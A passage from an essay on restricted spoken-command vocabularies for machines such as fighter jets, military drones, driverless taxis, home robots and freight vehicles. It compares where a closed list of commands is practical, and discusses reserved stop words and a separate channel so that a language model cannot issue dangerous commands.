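Eurofighter Typhoon pilots can give their aircraft spoken commands from a limited vocabulary. The system is speaker-dependent, so each pilot first records samples of the words. The aircraft confirms commands with a display or a sound. Pilots use the system for tasks such as changing radio channels or calling up information. Its designers left out weapon release and lowering the landing gear, which pilots do by hand.

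Typhoon pilots are trained, use a short list of spoken commands and get feedback on each one, but the aircraft's designers still didn't trust speech with the most dangerous actions. They were working with older speech recognition software, but a better recogniser would not remove the whole risk, because a pilot under stress can say the wrong word from the list more easily than operate a guarded switch by mistake.

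The other extreme is the US drone swarms that the Defense Innovation Unit wants commanders to direct in plain language. Their jobs are too varied for a short list of commands, as the sample order with "unless" showed. But armed forces already have fixed terms for the most important decision, when to fire. Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. "Weapons tight" limits them to targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons free" lets them fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. A commander could describe a search pattern in any words, while the software accepted permission to fire only through these three terms and a confirmation.

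An outsider might take "weapons free" to mean that nobody is armed, which is a good reason to limit such terms to trained people. Soldiers would also have to avoid the terms in ordinary conversation, as US artillery crews already do with "repeat", which orders them to fire the same mission again. Anyone who missed a message says "say again" instead.

Whether a machine can safely reject an order depends on the mission. A drone that rejects an order to attack a building does no immediate harm, and the commander can reword the order. If the drone is protecting troops under fire, the same delay may get them killed. There may be no time to confirm an order to intercept an incoming missile, so missile defences often work automatically within limits that people set beforehand. A constrained command language would make little difference to decisions made that quickly.

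### Road vehicles and home robots

Driverless taxis carry anyone with the app, including tourists, children with their parents and people who have been drinking. None of them will learn a command language for a ten-minute ride. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several US cities, lets passengers press a button to request that the car pull over. The car chooses where to stop, which is sensible because stopping in a fast lane could be more dangerous than driving on.

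A closed list of commands is even less practical for home robots. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid that owners can ask to do household chores. Visitors will use it too, its chores could involve almost anything in the house, and families don't have standard names for their cupboards. Rejecting a command would usually do no harm, but people would soon get tired of rejections and stop using the robot.

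Machines could realistically reserve a few words as commands. People already say "stop" to machines without being taught to, and Google's smart speakers let them silence an alarm that way without first saying "Hey Google". For a robot, a small separate program could detect the word and stop the movement directly, so that a fault in the language model could not block the command. Anyone should be able to stop the robot this way, in any language common in the area.

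"Stop" is not enough if the robot is already pressing on someone, so designers could add a second command, such as "let go", that makes the robot release its grip and back away. This command would need more care than "stop", because a robot carrying a pan of hot oil should not release it when someone says "let go of that idea". Each additional reserved word also increases the number of false alarms. If a robot overhears 10,000 words a day and mistakes one in 5,000 for a reserved word, it will stop for no reason twice a day. That is tolerable for a robot vacuuming a carpet, but perhaps not for one helping an elderly person out of a chair.

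### The machines compared

The table rates each kind of machine on the five tests. Surgical robots have two rows because holding a camera and cutting tissue are very different jobs.

| Machine | Small, trained group | Limited actions | Existing standard language | Safe response to rejection | Time to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Yes | Few message types, many routes | Yes | Usually in cruise | In cruise, seldom near the ground |
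| Ships | Yes | Yes, for helm and engines | Yes, but crews use it unevenly | Usually in open water | Usually |
| Industrial machines | Usually | Yes | For some, such as cranes | Usually | Usually |
| Surgical camera holders | Yes | Yes | No, but they need few words | Yes | Seldom needed |
| Surgical robots that cut | Yes | Main steps only | No | Unless the patient is bleeding | Usually |
| Military vehicles | Usually | Permission to fire, but not whole missions | For some orders | Depends on the mission | Not under attack |
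| Road vehicles | No | Few that passengers need | No | Not always | Sometimes |
| Home robots | No | No | No | Usually | Usually |

Some of these failures are easier to fix than others. A factory can train its staff and write its own list of commands within months, while shipping needed decades to develop its current phrases. Money could not reduce a household's chores to a short list or give a pilot more time before a collision. Industrial machines are therefore better candidates than aircraft in one respect, even though aviation has a far more developed language, because their owners decide who operates them and can usually let them stand still.

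### Restricting only the dangerous commands

Few of these machines are suited to using a closed list of commands for everything they do, but most have some actions for which a closed list would be practical. In a mixed design, operators request harmless actions in their own words and dangerous ones in a restricted form. The freight vehicle could accept "go and wait by the gate" in any wording but move at its highest speed only after an exact command containing FAST.

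Data link already distinguishes informing from commanding in a similar way, and this distinction is easy to apply because it depends on the type of message. Safe and dangerous actions are harder to distinguish because the difference depends on the machine's state. Designers would have to make the required form of a command depend on that state, so a sentence that worked for an operator in the morning might not work in the afternoon. The vehicle should then display the reason, such as "person in bay 12".

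The restriction also fails if the language model can produce the restricted command. An operator might say "hurry up", the model might write DELIVER BAY 12 FAST, and the parser would accept it. To prevent this, the designers have to give dangerous commands their own channel, such as a keypad or a microphone button connected only to the parser. A dangerous job could also get past the restriction if it were split into steps that are harmless on their own. For example, moving a can of compressed air and turning on a burner are both ordinary requests, but together they could heat the can.

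A further risk is that operators forget phrases they rarely use. In a fully constrained system they practise the form all day. In a mixed system they might need it once a month, and the phrase for a serious emergency perhaps once in a career. The controller who didn't connect "no gyro" with the right procedure shows how this can end. As an invented example, suppose that an operator's chance of recalling a phrase halves every six months without practice. After $m$ months it would be

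$$r = 2^{-m/6}.$$

An operator with monthly drills would have an 89% chance of recalling the phrase just before the next drill. The chance would fall to 71% with drills every three months and to 25% with one a year. Real forgetting is less regular than this, but a yard could measure how quickly its operators forget by asking them for the phrases without warning.

If the screen reads "Say DELIVER BAY 12 FAST to continue", operators won't have to remember the phrase, but they will learn to read it aloud without thinking. Saying the command will then take longer than pressing "yes" without being any more deliberate. A list of several valid commands is better, because the operator has to choose one. Designers can also make dangerous commands easier to remember by building them from words that operators use every day. For example, FAST is easy to remember if SLOW is part of the vehicle's routine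 vocabulary. FEMA encouraged everyday plain language for the same reason.

Designers also have to separate actions that are dangerous to carry out from those that are dangerous to delay. An exact phrase with a confirmation suits the first kind, such as firing a weapon, cutting a duct or driving fast. Stopping and letting go are dangerous to delay, so the machine should accept those commands from anyone in almost any words. Some actions, such as swerving to avoid a collision, are both. In airliners, the machine commands the humans in that case. When two aircraft get too close, their collision-avoidance equipment gives the pilots a short fixed command such as "Climb, climb", and the pilots obey it even if a controller has told them to do the opposite.
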